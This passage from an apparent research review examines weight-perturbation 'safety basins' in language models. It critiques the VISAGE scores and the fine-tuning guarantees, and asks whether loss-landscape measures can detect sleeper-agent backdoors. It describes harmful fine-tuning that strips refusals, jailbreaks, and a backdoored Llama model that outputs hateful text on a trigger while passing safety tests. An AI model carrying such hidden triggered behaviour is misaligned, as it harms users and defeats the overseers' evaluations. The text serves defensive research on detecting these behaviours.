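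The basin's flat bottom, steep sides and edge depend on both the model and the scoring rule. When Chen and colleagues scored the same Qwen model with likelihoods instead of right-or-wrong answers, the landscape was smooth. They still argue that the basin is more than an effect of the right-or-wrong threshold. Under noise of 0.01, the model changed the wording of its refusal to help hack a government database but still refused.

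The reported size of Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin also varies within the paper. Along one direction, the safety score is constant for noise up to 0.001. But according to a statistical test, more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01.

### How the perturbation is drawn and scaled

Chen and colleagues add noise of the same absolute size to every weight, so rescaling a network changes the width of its basin. Suppose we count the two-weight network as correct when its output is within 25% of the target, and add noise with standard deviation 0.05 to both weights. At (1, 1) the network is correct more than 99.9% of the time. At (10, 0.1), where it computes the same function, it is correct about 38% of the time.

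Peng and colleagues scale each layer's perturbation to the size of that layer's weights, which gives the same result at both points. The basins they measure therefore don't change when someone rescales whole layers, but can still change when someone rescales individual neurons.

The choice of direction matters even more. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, with perturbations of the same length as in the random tests. Along it, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. *AsFT* (2025) reports a similar contrast for safety alone. A model stays safe under large changes along the line between its weights before and after alignment training, but only under much smaller changes along a harmful direction.

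A model can sit in a wide basin and still be close to a cliff because it has so many weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of about seven billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 251, but typically only 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. If safety collapsed at a distance of 0.1 along one harmful direction, random noise of this size would almost never reveal it.

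Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a specific direction rather than a random one. Chen and colleagues measured a fine-tuning run on harmful examples that moved Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.071, far less than 251. Along the direction of such training, safety collapsed quickly while the other scores held up. A fine-tuned model may therefore still be unsafe even if it is well inside the basin as measured with random noise.

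Chen and colleagues accept this for harmful fine-tuning, but propose that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. To test this, they pretrained language models with 127 million parameters in several ways, then measured how much noise and fine-tuning each raised a model's loss on the kind of text it was pretrained on. All three models in the table started with a loss of about 3.1.

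| Pretraining method | Loss under the strongest noise | Loss after the longest move from fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a standard optimizer | 7.41 | 7.64 |
| AdamW with mild noise on the activations | 4.97 | 11.79 |
| Gradients computed at noisy weights | 3.52 | 4.57 |

The last method, the paper's own, did best on both tests, and the paper reports a strict correspondence between the two. But the model trained with noisy activations withstood random noise better than the AdamW model did and withstood fine-tuning much worse. Fine-tuning also moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as the random noise did. So at equal distances, random noise did much less damage than fine-tuning and did not set an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning.

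### A guarantee for fine-tuned models

The paper also contains a theorem that covers every direction, including the worst. Let P(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ after adding normal noise of standard deviation σ to each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

P(θ′) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The reason is that two clouds of noise overlap almost completely when their centres are much closer together than σ. The models sampled from them are then nearly the same, so their average scores can't differ much.

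For Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and an average safety score of at least 0.9. The theorem then guarantees a score of 0.61 after a move of 0.003, but only 0.02 after a move of 0.01, which they give as the size of the guaranteed region. All the fine-tuned models they measured had moved further, so far that the guarantee is practically zero. The distances were 0.071 for the run on harmful examples, 0.25 and 3.14 for two runs on ordinary instructions, and 152 for an officially fine-tuned version.

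Chen and colleagues reply that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction, so a model can usually move much further without harm. They also expect larger models to have wider basins and to need smaller moves to learn new tasks. But the theorem applies only to the noisy model, and the original model's score can still drop abruptly. A developer who wanted to rely on the theorem would therefore have to add random noise to the weights before deployment.

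### From a reading to a behaviour

Peng and colleagues measure the safety basin with a score called VISAGE. To compute it, they perturb the weights in three random directions by up to half the size of each layer, then average the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. They propose that a higher score means a lower risk from fine-tuning.

They tested this on two models. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3, although another table in the same paper gives Vicuna 77.4. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After a hundred examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The higher-scoring model complied less often, but with only two models the order would match the scores half the time by chance. Both models had also lost nearly all their safety training, so even the higher-scoring one had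 little protection left.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request. With the same weights, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default prompt, 20.8 with no prompt, and 85.7 with Llama-2's prompt. Other researchers have adopted the score anyway. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, cites its method's VISAGE score of 56.1, higher than those of the methods it compares against, as evidence that the method makes safety more robust.

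An average over a neighbourhood can also make a model look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, stopped working after a slight change to the weights. But users talk to the unperturbed model, on which those jailbreaks work.

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give dangerous advice on unrelated topics. Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which such data push Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with the direction for secure code. The model became unsafe much sooner along the insecure-code direction, but its general knowledge held up equally well along both. The measurement therefore detected a harmful change that a knowledge test would have missed. But they already knew which data to suspect, and they measured safety by sending the model harmful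 requests.

### Rare inputs and hidden behaviour

An overseer may worry most about behaviour that never appears in testing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt begins with a certain trigger, but is otherwise helpful and harmless. Models like this are called sleeper agents, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that they pass standard safety evaluations.

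Adding a third weight, c, to the two-weight network shows why measures based on the average loss can miss such behaviour. The new weight acts only when the input contains a trigger, so the network multiplies ordinary inputs by ab and triggered inputs by ab + c. On ordinary inputs the loss is still ½(ab − 1)², which doesn't depend on c. With a = b = 1, the network treats triggered inputs correctly if c = 0 and reverses their sign if c = −2. But the loss on ordinary inputs has the same shape around both networks, so they have the same sharpness, LLC, local volume and average loss under the local posterior, and neither more samples nor a better sampler can distinguish them.

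Including a few triggered inputs may not help much. If one input in a million has the trigger, the curvature along c is about 10⁻⁶. At the correct network, this curvature raises the exact LLC by ½ but raises the estimate by only about 0.03 when nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1.

Hoogland's approach can partly address this problem by changing the data. An overseer can measure the LLC on a different dataset, as in the experiment with code, or use susceptibilities to predict the effect of a small shift in the data. If the new data include the trigger, these measurements could distinguish the two networks. But an overseer who has the trigger can run the model on it and read the output.

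The example is also extreme, because its hidden behaviour has a weight of its own. In a real network, learning a hidden behaviour probably also changes weights that ordinary inputs use, which could leave a trace. Poisoning left one in the local volume of Scherlis and Belrose's classifier, even on clean images. For the sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked phrases about deployment first. These are close in meaning to the real trigger, although none of them set off the hateful output.

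That method and the one in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* examine activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input. No published study appears to have tested whether the LLC, a susceptibility or a sharpness measure can tell a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour from a matched clean one. Researchers could test this on small models now by training several clean and several backdoored copies with different seeds, keeping the trigger out of the evaluation data, and fixing the sampler settings in advance. A measure would pass if it clearly separated the two groups despite the variation within each, and still did so after the researchers rescaled the weights.
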